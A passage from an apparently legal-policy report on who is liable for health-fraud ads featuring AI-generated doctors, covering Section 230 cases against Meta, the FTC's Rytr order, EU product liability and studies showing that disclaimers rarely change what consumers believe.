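The laws at issue were the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and, for drugs such as narcotics, the Controlled Substances Act. Because these are federal criminal laws, Section 230, which shields online services from much liability for other people's content, did not block the case. Prosecutors did not have to show that any advertisement was false, because a pharmacy could describe a drug accurately and still break the law by shipping it. The case is therefore a limited precedent for false health claims, where someone has to evaluate whether the claim is false.

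The $500 million combined Google's gross revenue from the advertisements with the pharmacies' gross revenue from American customers. Koustas and Fleder (2011), in *Google to pay $500 Million Regarding Pharmacy Advertising; What is Next?*, note that this was far more than Google had earned. They infer that prosecutors had threatened criminal charges, which the agreement allowed the company to avoid. They also ask whether the government will now pursue other businesses that publish advertisements, and find no answer in the agreement.

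Google learned of the investigation in late May 2009. In March 2010 it stopped letting Canadian pharmacies advertise to users in the United States and required American pharmacies to be accredited by the pharmacy boards' association, which inspects them in person. Fewer than 20 online pharmacies had this accreditation. Google also hired an outside company to search for advertisements that got past its filters. In *Google to settle drug probe for $500 million* (2011), the company says that with hindsight it should not have allowed the advertisements.

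One investigation closed AdWords to a whole group of sellers, including those that investigators had never identified. Licensed Canadian pharmacies that sold genuine medicines also lost access. An FDA official called the result a "fundamental transformation" of online pharmacy advertising, but neither the government's announcement nor Schmidt's answers show how much illegal sales fell. Schmidt described a continuing "arms race" with sellers who evaded the filters.

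### Knowledge, control and profit

The businesses and people in these cases usually knew about the problem, could have stopped it, and made money from it. Warnings often helped show what they knew. Park had received a letter from the FDA, Marketing Architects had seen a client sued, and Google had heard from the pharmacy boards. A regulator who can't find a seller can still write to a business that serves the seller, making it harder for that business to claim it didn't know.

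These rules work best against people with money and a fixed address. The berry seller uses an AI-generated doctor to claim that his extract cures diabetes, and his case shows how the rules might apply to such doctors.

| Party | What the government must show | Difficulty in the berry case |
|---|---|---|
| Officer, criminal misbranding | Authority to prevent or correct the violation | Finding out who runs the shop |
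| Officer, FTC case | Participation or control, and some knowledge | Finding out who runs the shop |
| Agency or video studio | It knew or should have known | Enforcing an order abroad |
| Expert endorser | No real expertise, or no proper evaluation | The doctor does not exist |
| Publisher | Knowledge, or perhaps reason to know | The FTC has avoided such cases |

A studio that generates the doctor does much the same work as an advertising agency, and its staff can hardly deny knowing that the doctor is invented. If the studio is in China, however, collecting money from it may be much harder than proving what its staff knew.

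### When the endorser does not exist

Wright risked money and his reputation when he recommended Thermalean, and a seller who wanted a real endorsement had to find a doctor willing to take that risk. That doctor might refuse, or might later testify against the seller. Generative AI lets a seller use a synthetic doctor instead, and nobody can fine a synthetic doctor or take away its licence.

The seller remains responsible for what the invented doctor says. Under the FTC's Guides, an endorser "could be or appear to be" a person, and an advertiser may be liable even when the endorser is not. A "dog influencer's" posts count as endorsements if a manufacturer sends the dog's owner free food coupons and asks for the posts. The Guides are the FTC's interpretation of the law and do not bind courts as a statute would, but the agency had already objected to an invented endorser in the "Jill Moore"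 case.

An invented doctor may make the FTC's case easier. She has no qualifications and has never examined the product, so her endorsement fails the test for experts whether or not the berries work. The seller might argue that she is only a presenter, since the Guides do not count an announcer who plainly speaks for the company as an endorser. That argument would be hard to maintain if she calls herself a doctor and describes her patients.

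If an affiliate invented her, the seller may still be liable. Under the Guides, advertisers should instruct their endorsers, monitor them and act when they break the rules, with no exception for companies with small teams, such as Wellness Nest. But the FTC would first have to show a business connection between the seller and whoever posted the video. Full Fact could not establish one in the Taylor-Robinson case.

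## Can the advertising platform or the AI developer be held liable?

The FTC may never find the affiliate who posted the berry video, but it can easily find the platform that carried it and the company whose AI generated the doctor. In the United States, anyone who sues the platform usually has to overcome a legal immunity before a court will consider whether the platform did anything wrong. An AI developer may not have that immunity, but showing that the developer broke a law is harder.

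### Section 230

Under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service does not count as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A magazine that prints the berry seller's advertisement is its publisher and could in principle be liable for it, but Facebook can run the same advertisement for the same money without counting as its publisher.

The immunity does not extend to federal criminal law, so prosecutors could make Google forfeit $500 million over pharmacy advertisements in 2011. But it blocks many civil claims. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, explains in American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout* that courts have widely applied the immunity to fraudulent advertisements since a 2009 case against Google.

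A service loses the immunity for content that it created or developed, even in part. Since the 2008 Roommates.com case, courts have asked whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. Facebook would contribute to the false claim in the berry video if it added the caption "Throw away your insulin", but not if it only put a border around the video.

### LeadClick and the fake news sites

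The FTC has already used this exception against health fraud. LeanSpa sold colon cleanses and other weight-loss products, and paid a company called LeadClick Media to manage the affiliates who promoted them. Some affiliates used fake news sites with articles styled to look like journalism. LeadClick argued that Section 230 protected it from liability for what the affiliates published.

In *FTC v. LeadClick Media, LLC* (2016), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected that argument and upheld an order for LeadClick to pay $11.9 million. According to the FTC, LeadClick knew that the news sites were fake and helped create their content. It also bought advertising space from real news sites and resold it to affiliates. The judges wrote that LeadClick's role "far exceeded that of neutral assistance", as quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2016).

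Manatt's *Second Circuit Affirms Liability for Manager of Affiliate Marketers* reports that the judges also gave a broader reason, holding LeadClick liable for its own deceptive conduct because it managed the network, knew about the fake sites and let affiliates keep using them. Goldman worried in the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Does the FTC Get a Free Pass From Section 230?* that the ruling might let consumer protection agencies ignore Section 230 immunity in some cases. An agency can describe almost any failure to stop a deception as a deceptive practice in itself, although LeadClick did much more than fail to act.

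The LeadClick precedent fits those who organise affiliates better than it fits ordinary platforms. A company that recruits affiliates for a supplement shop and keeps paying them despite knowing that they use synthetic doctors is in much the same position as LeadClick. A platform that runs its own shop and pays creators a commission, as TikTok does, is closer to that position than one that only sells advertising space, but the FTC would still have to show that the platform knew about the deception.

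### Two rulings on the same day

On 24 March 2026, Richard Seeborg, the chief judge of the federal district court in Northern California, ruled on two lawsuits against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over advertisements for Chinese penny stocks. Scammers impersonated financial experts, drew people into WhatsApp groups and talked them into buying the shares, whose price then collapsed. Synthetic doctor videos use much the same technique, borrowing an expert's authority to sell something.

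The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* were investors who had bought the shares. They say the scheme cost investors more than $300 million. One advertisement used the name and image of Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, to promote a free trading group with supposed daily returns of 30% to 40%.

The investors focused on three tools that Meta offers to advertisers. Two choose or recombine images, text and layouts to suit different viewers. The third, Advantage+ Creative, uses generative AI to write new text and make new images. According to the investors, the scammers used these tools to produce at least 86 versions of the Subramanian advertisement.

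Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. His opinion, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) prints at length, relies partly on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement about making 10% a week. The tool produced versions with new claims, including one that offered "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would never have produced such language without a scammer's prompt, but considered the language "still the creation of Meta".

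In *Suddeth v. Meta*, financial professionals whose identities scammers had used in advertisements sued Meta, arguing that it had helped develop the advertisements by targeting and widely distributing them. Judge Seeborg of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in his *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026). He called Meta's distribution tools "content neutral" and noted that only the scammers had chosen to use the professionals' faces and invent their endorsements.

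| | *Bouck* | *Suddeth* |
|---|---|---|
| Who sued | Investors who lost money | Professionals whom scammers impersonated |
| What Meta allegedly did | Generated some of the text and images | Targeted and amplified the advertisements |
| Section 230 ruling | No immunity at this stage | Immunity from most of the claims |
| What happened next | Judge dismissed the case in June under securities law | Professionals amended their complaint, and Meta again asked for dismissal |

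The scammers in the two cases may have used Meta's system in the same way. The *Suddeth* complaint alleged that the scammers alone created the advertisements, and that the full extent of Meta's role was hidden in Meta's records. A victim who sees a finished advertisement can't tell whether Meta's AI wrote it, but has to allege that it did before a court will order Meta to hand over those records.

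Meta's liability for health fraud depends heavily on whether the seller makes the advertisement with Meta's tools. If the berry seller buys a finished video for $10 and uploads it, Meta has only distributed it, as in *Suddeth*. If he gives Meta's Advantage+ Creative a photograph of berries and a line about blood sugar, and it suggests "End your need for insulin", the case looks like *Bouck*. Sellers can easily make synthetic doctors with other companies' tools, so the exception may not apply to the doctor, although it might apply to a caption that Meta's tool wrote beneath her.

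The *Suddeth* order also rejects other arguments that a doctor might make. Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property, but in the federal courts of the western United States the exception does not cover a person's state-law rights over their own name and face. The professionals also could not rely on Meta's terms of service, which forbid advertisers to run scams, because Seeborg found no specific promise by Meta to remove scams. David Taylor-Robinson, whose face a TikTok account used to sell a probiotic, would probably meet the same obstacles if he sued in California.

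Neither case is a strong precedent. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that the judge in *Bouck* assumed the investors' allegations were true and made no findings about what Meta did, and that the ruling does not bind other courts. Goldman considers the ruling and a similar one from 2024 outliers. He notes that the appeals court that reviews Seeborg's decisions keeps rejecting attempts to get around Section 230 by pointing to a platform's algorithms.

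*Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the *Suddeth* professionals have since dropped their claims about the advertisements and conceded that the impersonation took place only in encrypted WhatsApp groups. At a later hearing, the judge called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

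### Why a false cure is different from a penny stock

On 11 June 2026 Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* after all, under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, a 1998 law that bars certain state-law class actions by people who say false statements led them to buy securities. To get past Section 230, the investors had argued that Meta helped write the false statements. Meta replied that this made the suit a securities case, and Seeborg agreed. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* describes this as a familiar pattern, in which an argument that defeats the immunity then causes the case to fail on other grounds.

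In July another judge in the same district dismissed two similar suits over Meta's AI tools for the same reason. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports that the suits involved nearly $30 million in losses.

Berry extract isn't a security, so the 1998 law wouldn't stop people who bought it as a diabetes cure from making the *Bouck* argument. They would still have to show that Meta's tool wrote the false claim and that Meta knew enough to be responsible for it.

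Buyers might also have to show that they reasonably believed the advertisement. Seeborg thought a jury could infer that Meta knew about the fraud because the stock advertisements were "facially ridiculous". In 43(B)log's *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, law professor Rebecca Tushnet asks how anyone could reasonably have relied on advertisements that ridiculous. The same problem arises with health claims. "Cures diabetes" is so plainly false that Meta should notice, but Meta could argue that a sensible buyer would notice too. "Supports healthy blood sugar" is more reasonable to believe, but it gives Meta much less reason to suspect fraud. The buyers' best reply is probably that a platform with an advertising review system knows more about miracle cures than a frightened patient does.

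### Santa Clara County's suit

The first big test involving health claims may come from a local government. On 11 May 2026, Santa Clara County sued Meta on behalf of the people of California under the state's false advertising and unfair competition laws. According to Fortune (2026), the scams the county lists include supposed cures for incurable diseases and supplements that do not work.

Santa Clara County's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) cites research by Reset Tech, a non-profit that collected more than 350,000 advertisements for "clickbait cures" on Facebook from 2020 to 2026. Between 2023 and 2026, Facebook took down 5,339 of 22,320 pages that advertised health scams, or about 24%.

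The county argues that Meta helps create scam advertisements through its AI tools. It points out that Meta warns in its terms that the tools may produce misleading content, while also claiming ownership rights over their output. It also accuses Meta of deceiving the public about how hard it fights scams. The county wants an injunction, restitution and civil penalties, according to Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann's *People of the State of California v. Meta* (2026), a summary by one of the county's law firms.

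Meta says it will fight the suit, which it says relies on a Reuters report that distorts its motives. It says it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025. The county, citing Reuters, alleges that users see scam advertisements 15 billion times a day. The two figures are compatible because Meta counts advertisements and the county counts each time someone sees one.

By early December 2026, no court appeared to have decided whether Section 230 blocks the suit. Goldman thinks it could, because the county is suing under state law. The county could argue that Section 230 doesn't protect Meta's own assurances, since Meta wrote them itself, but Seeborg rejected a similar argument in *Suddeth*. Another federal judge in California did the same when users accused Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams,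 For Now*. The county's case is in state court, which does not have to follow either ruling.

The argument about AI tools is more promising if the county can show that the tools wrote false claims about cures. The county alleges in its complaint that more than a million advertisers used Meta's generative tools to make over 15 million advertisements in one month. Its main example of a tool making an advertisement more misleading is the Reuters experiment, which concerned investments. The county will need Meta's records to learn how many cancer and diabetes advertisements the tools helped write.

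### Supplying the means to deceive

A developer such as OpenAI may supply the software that writes a false claim without showing the claim to the public. The FTC can still act under the means and instrumentalities doctrine, which makes a firm liable for giving others what they use to deceive consumers. A federal appeals court applied the doctrine in a 1963 case against the Waltham Watch company.

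The FTC recognises at least three situations in which the doctrine applies. A supplier can be liable for giving sellers deceptive marketing material, as when a supplement manufacturer sends shops a leaflet that falsely claims its product cures a disease. It can be liable for supplying an inherently deceptive product or service, such as forged medical diplomas. It can also be liable for supplying an otherwise legitimate product if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law.

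In September 2024 the FTC applied the doctrine to Rytr, whose AI writing service had more than 40 uses, from emails to advertisements. The FTC objected only to the tool for writing testimonials and reviews. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* explains that the tool could produce an unlimited number of detailed, genuine-sounding reviews from very little input. Some subscribers had used it to generate tens of thousands of reviews. The FTC argued that fake reviews were probably the tool's only use, and also accused Rytr of an unfair practice. Rytr settled in December 2024 and agreed to stop offering the tool.

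Two of the five commissioners dissented. A year later one of them, Andrew Ferguson, was chairman, and the White House had told the agency to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. In December 2025, Ferguson and the only other remaining commissioner cancelled the settlement, with Rytr's consent, through the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*.

They concluded that Rytr fitted none of the three situations. Rytr had not itself created deceptive marketing material, and its tool had an honest use because a real customer might want a first draft to edit. The FTC knew that some subscribers had generated reviews in bulk, but it had not alleged that any of these reviews were published, or that Rytr knew of any being published. The unfairness claim failed because the FTC had no evidence of substantial injury to consumers and had not shown that any injury outweighed the tool's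 benefits. Ferguson had warned in his dissent that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils, typewriters and billboards.

The case for the original order is better than the comparison to a pencil implies, because a pencil doesn't make up a patient's experience. If someone types "berry capsules, five stars" and gets back a story about lower blood sugar and better sleep, the tool made up those details. It is also hard to think of an honest reason to generate ten thousand reviews, though a person can have one for generating a single review. The order also left Rytr free to offer its other services.

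The main argument for cancelling the ban is that the FTC never identified a fake review that had reached the public, even though it could have looked online for reviews by a few of the tool's heaviest users. Banning one small company's tool would also have achieved little, since any general chatbot can write a review. The timing of the cancellation was plainly political, but Ferguson had made the same legal objections before Donald Trump returned to office.

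On balance, the 2025 commissioners were right that the complaint had a serious gap. But a better-researched complaint against a similar tool should not necessarily fail, and no court has ruled on the question in Rytr's case. A future commission could try again. Hogan Lovells expects state regulators may take up more of this work in the meantime.

The doctrine would treat a general video generator very differently from a studio that specialises in selling fake endorsements.

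| Situation | Rytr, in the FTC's 2025 view | General video generator | Studio selling videos of invented doctors who praise supplements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies deceptive marketing material | No, its customers might have made some | Probably not | Yes |
| Sells something inherently deceptive | No, it can draft honest reviews | No, hospitals and film-makers can use it | Probably |
| Knows or has reason to know of the deception | The FTC never alleged that it did | Only for particular customers | Almost certainly |

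The FTC and Seeborg also disagree about who creates AI-generated text. Seeborg treated the words Meta's tool produced as Meta's own, while the FTC treated the reviews Rytr's tool produced as the work of Rytr's customers. They were applying different laws, but a developer's liability could depend on which view other courts adopt.

### What would a developer have to know?

Every large AI developer knows, at least from news reports, that some people use its products for health fraud, but such general knowledge is rarely enough to make it liable. In *Bouck*, Judge Seeborg accepted that under California law a company aids and abets a fraud only if it knows about that particular fraud, not merely that illegal things happen on its platform.

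But Seeborg found two ways Meta might have known. Its review system had checked the advertisements before they ran, and a scammer had allegedly typed the scheme into Meta's AI tool. Meta answered that its review was largely automated. This did not persuade him, because Meta had chosen to automate the review.

Tushnet objects that Meta didn't actually know about these advertisements, and that the ruling punishes it for reviewing advertisements automatically rather than not at all. Goldman thinks the judge dealt too quickly with the hard question of when a company knows something that only its machines have processed.

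This question matters even more for developers, because prompts can be much more explicit than advertisements. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for a script in which a doctor tells people with diabetes to stop taking insulin and buy berry capsules. If a developer counts as knowing everything its software processes, it knows about every such request, however many it receives. If only what its employees have read counts, it can avoid knowing by telling them not to read prompts.

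The FTC's "reason to know" standard offers a middle way, under which liability depends on what a company should have realised from the information it had. A single prompt would seldom be enough, because the same script could be for a television drama or a training course on fraud. A regulator's letter naming an account would be much stronger evidence, as would an account that generates hundreds of fake doctors a day, all recommending the same capsules. A developer that hosts its own model can see such patterns, and it usually has payment details for its business customers.

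This standard could still discourage developers from monitoring misuse, because their own records could be used as evidence against them. A defence modelled on the "reasonable inquiries" defence in the Marketing Architects settlement could address this. It would protect developers that look for fraud and close the accounts involved, but not those that ignore warnings.

Whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's developer is unsettled. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* explains that the user's prompt helps shape the answer, which gives developers an argument that someone else provided the content. Goldman reads *Bouck* as supporting the opposite view, since a model that writes something new has created that content. *The Invisible Risks* also recommends that Congress remove any immunity for harmful AI-generated health content and extend malpractice law to chatbots that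 give medical guidance. Malpractice law would suit cases where a chatbot gives a patient bad advice, but it is a poor fit for cases where a seller asks a chatbot for a script and gets what he wanted.

### Germany and the European Union

In May 2026, a Munich court ruled against Google over AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above its search results. Some summaries had contained false claims about certain publishers, and the court told Google not to repeat them. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* reports that the court regarded the summaries as Google's own statements because the system evaluates and rewrites its sources instead of just pointing to them. The protections for ordinary search results therefore did not apply. Google also could not escape responsibility by advising people to check the answers.

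The ruling is preliminary and contested, and it concerned reputations rather than health, but its reasoning could matter for medical disinformation. Under that reasoning, if Google's AI summary repeated a claim from fifty websites that a berry cures diabetes, Google would be responsible for the claim as its own statement. However, the publishers in Munich could sue because the false claims were about them, and it is less clear who could sue over a false claim about a berry before a patient gets hurt.

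The ruling also has little bearing on scripts, because Google shows its summaries directly to the public. When a seller posts a chatbot's text as a doctor's words, the seller makes the statement to the public, and the developer is at most a supplier.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive requires a manufacturer to compensate people injured by its defective product, even if it was not careless. The directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. If the technology is so complex that a victim would struggle excessively to prove the case, a court can presume that the product was defective or that it caused the injury. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have to write it into national law by that date.

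The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, so a patient could not use it to recover money spent on a supplement that doesn't work. Its recitals, which guide courts in interpreting it, also exclude information as such, including the contents of media files and e-books. A video of an AI-generated doctor is therefore probably not a product, although the software that generated it is.

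A patient who stopped taking insulin because of such a video would have to argue that the video generator was defective, perhaps because it lacked basic safeguards. Under the directive, courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product. Developers can foresee that some customers will make videos of fake doctors, but courts have not yet decided whether a product is defective because a criminal used it to deceive someone else. A person who followed a chatbot's dangerous advice would have a simpler case.

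The directive may help more with claims about the supplement itself. If contaminated capsules make someone ill and the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer. If there is no importer or authorised representative in the EU, the company that stored and shipped the capsules may be liable. The victim does not have to prove who made the video in either case.

### Models that anyone can download

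Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model themselves and change it. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* notes that conversations with such self-hosted models are visible only to the people who run them. The developer can't review prompts or close accounts, and usually doesn't know who its users are.

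The means and instrumentalities doctrine therefore hardly applies to the developer of a general open-weight model. The model has many honest uses, so it isn't inherently deceptive, and the developer has no specific customer whose plans it could know about. The doctrine could still apply to a business that downloads the model, adapts it to produce doctors' endorsements and sells access to supplement shops. It would have customers, records and possibly an address.

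The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who shares a model would probably qualify. A large company that gives away its weights to attract paying customers might not, and some models described as open have licences too restrictive to count as open source. A manufacturer that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that product, even though the software's supplier is not.

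If liability depends on whether the developer knew about the fraud, a developer that publishes its model's weights gets more protection than one that runs its own service, even though the one running a service can do more to stop fraud. Legislators could instead base liability on what the developer did before release, such as whether it tested how readily the model writes false claims about cures and how easily users can remove its safeguards. This would be fairer to developers that can't monitor their users, but even careful testing couldn't prevent every later change to the model.

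Remedies are also weaker for open-weight models. Rytr could comply with the 2024 order by switching off a feature on its own website. If a court ordered a developer to withdraw an open-weight model, the developer could stop offering it, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using their copies.

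## Do required disclosures change what people believe?

A disclosure rule is less restrictive than a ban because it lets a seller keep making a claim as long as the audience also receives a fact that limits what the claim means. The United States has relied on disclosure rules for supplements since 1994, and several governments now want to use them for AI-generated people in advertisements.

### Why US courts prefer a disclaimer to a ban

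Durk Pearson and Sandy Shaw sold dietary supplements and wanted to print four health claims on the labels. One linked antioxidant vitamins to a lower risk of some cancers, and another linked omega-3 fatty acids to a lower risk of heart disease. The FDA had to approve such claims in advance, and did so only if there was "significant scientific agreement" among experts that the evidence supported them. It turned down all four. It also refused to allow weaker claims with a disclaimer, because it doubted that shoppers could tell which claims were preliminary.

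The sellers lost in the trial court but won on appeal to the D.C. Circuit in *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999). *Consumer Perceptions of Qualified Health Claims in Advertising* (Murphy, 2005) explains that, after this and later rulings, the FDA can't ban a health claim unless it shows that a disclaimer would fail to convey how strong the evidence is. In *Whitaker v. Thompson* (2002), a federal court in Washington thought a disclaimer might be enough even if only a third of the studies supported the claim.

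The argument for requiring a disclaimer instead of banning a weakly supported claim is that the claim may turn out to be true. A ban keeps it from everyone, including people who would have read the disclaimer and made a sensible decision. But a disclaimer is a good substitute for a ban only if people notice it, understand it and adjust their beliefs. Legal argument can't show whether they do, so the FTC and the FDA ran experiments.

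Congress had already made a similar compromise in the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, which lets a seller describe how a supplement affects the body without FDA approval. The label must carry a notice that begins "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration" and adds that the product is not meant to treat or prevent any disease. With that notice, a seller who has some evidence could print "supports healthy blood sugar" on a bottle of berry capsules.

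A 2015 review in *Health Affairs* covered 11 studies of how people respond to supplement disclaimers. Consumers either missed the disclaimers or said they made no difference, according to the Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact*. In randomised tests, people viewed a product much the same way whether or not it carried the disclaimer. Many still believed that the FDA had evaluated the product after reading that it had not.

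The largest survey in the review covered 3,500 adults. Among supplement users, 48.8% wrongly agreed that products such as herbal remedies and weight-loss supplements need government approval for effectiveness before sale, as did 45% of non-users. The notice should correct this belief, and the survey suggests how common it is, though it didn't test a particular label. Even someone who understands the notice learns only that an agency has not assessed the claim, not whether the product works.

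### "Results not typical"

From 1980, the FTC gave advertisers a safe harbour for testimonials. They could feature a customer who had lost 70 pounds, even if hardly anyone else had, as long as they clearly stated that such results were not typical.

Hastak and Mazis (2003) tested this kind of warning for the FTC in *The Effect of Consumer Testimonials and Disclosures on Ad Communication*. In seven shopping malls, they recruited 200 supplement users who reported breathing problems, low energy or chronic pain. Four in five were at least 60 years old. One group read only a letter praising a supplement. Five other groups also read a booklet of 18 testimonials. For four of those five, each page of the booklet ended with a boxed disclaimer in bold 14-point type, which is far more prominent than the usual fine print.

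The researchers then asked participants how many people who tried the supplement would benefit. The table shows the share of each group who thought at least half would.

| What people read | Breathing | Energy | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 11.8% | 29.4% | 11.8% |
| Booklet, no disclaimer | 70.6% | 70.6% | 79.4% |
| Booklet, long disclaimer that made "no medical claims" | 75.8% | 96.5% | 82.3% |
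| Booklet, short disclaimer that testimonials "do not imply" similar results | 70.6% | 82.3% | 76.5% |
| Booklet, "You are not likely to have similar results" | 74.3% | 85.7% | 71.4% |
| Booklet, testimonials "do not prove our product works" | 70.6% | 73.5% | 67.6% |

None of the disclaimers significantly lowered any of the figures. Only one of the 132 people who saw a disclaimer mentioned it when asked what the materials had communicated. When asked directly whether there had been a disclaimer, 27% to 48% could recall its point, depending on the version.

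Each group had only about 35 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. A disclaimer would have had to lower a figure of 70% by roughly 22 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. But most of the figures for breathing and energy stayed the same or went up, whereas a weak but useful warning would have tended to lower them. The disclaimer was also only one sentence, and it had to counter eighteen testimonials.

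In 2004 Hastak and Mazis tested advertisements in which customers gave specific results, such as losing 48 to 72 pounds. The FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2008) reports that, without a disclaimer, about 33% of people thought at least half of new users would lose 48 pounds or more. With a warning that the testimonials came from "a few people" and that similar results were unlikely, about 19% thought so. Both figures exclude the roughly 3% who gave such an answer even when the advertisement contained no numbers.

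Another version of the advertisement said that the average user loses 10 pounds, and this disclosure removed the misleading impression. Only 3.23% of the people who saw this version expected half of new users to lose 48 pounds, almost the same share as among people who saw no figures.

The disclaimer "not typical" leaves readers to guess how unusual a result is, and hopeful readers can overestimate their own chances of achieving it. A statement such as "the average user loses 10 pounds" gives them a specific figure. The FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2009) ended the safe harbour for such disclaimers in December 2009. An advertiser whose testimonials imply typical results now needs evidence that those results are typical. Without that evidence, the advertiser should state what customers can generally expect.

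Advertisers objected that two studies of printed advertisements were too little evidence for a rule covering every medium, and that a new company can't know its customers' average results. The law firm Kelley Drye submitted a telephone survey in which most people expected their own results to differ from those in a testimonial. The FTC replied that respondents had not seen an actual advertisement, and that 31% of those asked about weight-loss programmes expected to do at least as well as the person in the testimonial. The objection about new companies is fair, though they can still advertise without extraordinary testimonials.

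The rule works best for products that have some effect. A company selling a weight-loss programme can measure how much weight its customers lose and publish the average. The berry seller has no measurements, and if the extract does nothing, he would never print the honest disclosure that the average customer's diabetes did not improve.

### Disclaimers that worked

The FTC found some wording that changed how people judged scientific evidence. Murphy, Hoppock and Rusk (1998), in *Generic Copy Test of Food Health Claims in Advertising*, showed 29 test advertisements to about 1,700 shoppers in 12 cities, 60 for each advertisement. Some were for an invented vitamin supplement called ACE, which supposedly reduced the risk of cancer. Participants rated how sure scientists were of this benefit, from 1 (very unsure) to 5 (very sure).

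When the advertisement said that scientists had proven the benefit, the average rating was 3.85. A version with a milder qualification, which called the research promising but said scientists would not be sure until they completed longer studies, scored 3.39, not a significant drop. A version with a stronger qualification, which said it was "too early to tell for sure" and that some recent studies had failed to find any protection, scored 2.88, a significant drop of almost a point. Results were similar for an invented margarine when its advertisement mentioned a continuing scientific debate.

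The effective disclaimers gave readers a reason to doubt the claim. A failed study is evidence against the claim, whereas an unfinished study may still succeed, and the word "promising" encourages readers to expect that it will. The effective disclaimers were also plainly worded and contained little that a reader could take as praise.

An even stronger warning mentioned a study in which high doses of an antioxidant might have increased cancer among smokers. This warning made people less interested in buying the vitamins, even though it didn't lower the ratings of scientific certainty any further.

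Plain wording mattered in other parts of the experiment too. When an advertisement for cheese gave the saturated fat in grams and as a share of the recommended daily amount, about 40% of people concluded that the cheese was low in saturated fat. When it described the cheese as high in saturated fat and warned about heart disease, about 85% understood. But in an advertisement for sliced turkey with less than half the sodium of other brands, plainly stating that the turkey was not a low-sodium food made no significant difference. Murphy and colleagues suggest that people struggle to reconcile good and bad news about the same ingredient.

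By 2003 the evidence for antioxidants had weakened, and Murphy tested tougher wording on 480 shoppers. One advertisement for ACE had a box saying that most studies had failed to show that the vitamins reduce the risk of cancer. On a seven-point scale of certainty, the average answer was 3.33, about right for evidence that the FDA graded C on a scale from A to D. But only 28% of people answered in the right range. About 35% thought the evidence was stronger than it was and 33% thought it was weaker, so the average was about right mostly because these errors cancelled out.

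The FTC can treat an advertisement as deceptive if it misleads about a fifth of the people who see it. All three disclaimers that Murphy tested on the vitamin advertisements failed by that standard.

Very weak evidence was even harder to convey. Murphy gave some participants a non-promotional fact sheet about heart disease and lycopene, a nutrient in tomatoes. It stated explicitly that nobody knew whether lycopene supplements had any benefit, yet at least half of its readers rated the evidence as stronger than it was. A one-line disclosure under an advertisement is unlikely to work better than a page of neutral explanation.

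### When a warning makes a claim more believable

School grades seem like an obvious way to show how strong the evidence for a claim is, since people know that a C is worse than an A. In a study for the FDA, *Effects of Strength of Science Disclaimers on the Communication Impacts*, Derby and Levy (2005) tested graded and worded disclaimers on 1,920 shoppers in five malls. Each person looked at two food labels, one with a disclaimer and one without. Some disclaimers used phrases such as "limited and not conclusive", and others gave the evidence a grade of B, C or D.

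People did not rate evidence described as "very limited and preliminary" as significantly weaker than evidence described as "promising but not conclusive". They did understand letter grades, and rated D evidence below B evidence. But they were more certain about a claim that tuna reduces the risk of heart disease when the label graded the evidence B than when it gave no grade. A C had the same effect on a claim about eggs and cancer. Only a D, on a claim about spaghetti sauce, made people less certain.

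Derby and Levy suggest that shoppers treat both the claim and the disclaimer as marketing, and that they trust a company more when it admits its evidence is only fairly good because it looks balanced. This explanation fits the results, although the experiment didn't test it directly. Alternatively, shoppers may not have realised that an ungraded claim had met the FDA's highest standard.

The FDA's online follow-up in 2007, *Experimental Study of Qualified Health Claims*, had a planned sample of 7,440 adults and tested 124 versions of food and supplement labels. One of the labeling systems gave the best-supported claims an explicit A. The results were a little better. Disclaimers for C and D evidence generally lowered people's ratings of the science, but those for B evidence often did not. People again thought that products with a B or C grade were more likely to prevent disease than products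 whose claims had no grade. The FDA concluded that none of the systems was entirely effective.

In *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising* (2012), Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong reviewed 18 experiments and reported that compulsory disclaimers increased confusion in all of them. In the 15 that measured perceptions, attitudes or decisions, the disclaimers were useless or harmful. In their own experiment on a disclaimer for dentists' advertisements in Florida, people who saw the disclaimer were more likely to recommend the dentist who lacked credentials in implant dentistry.

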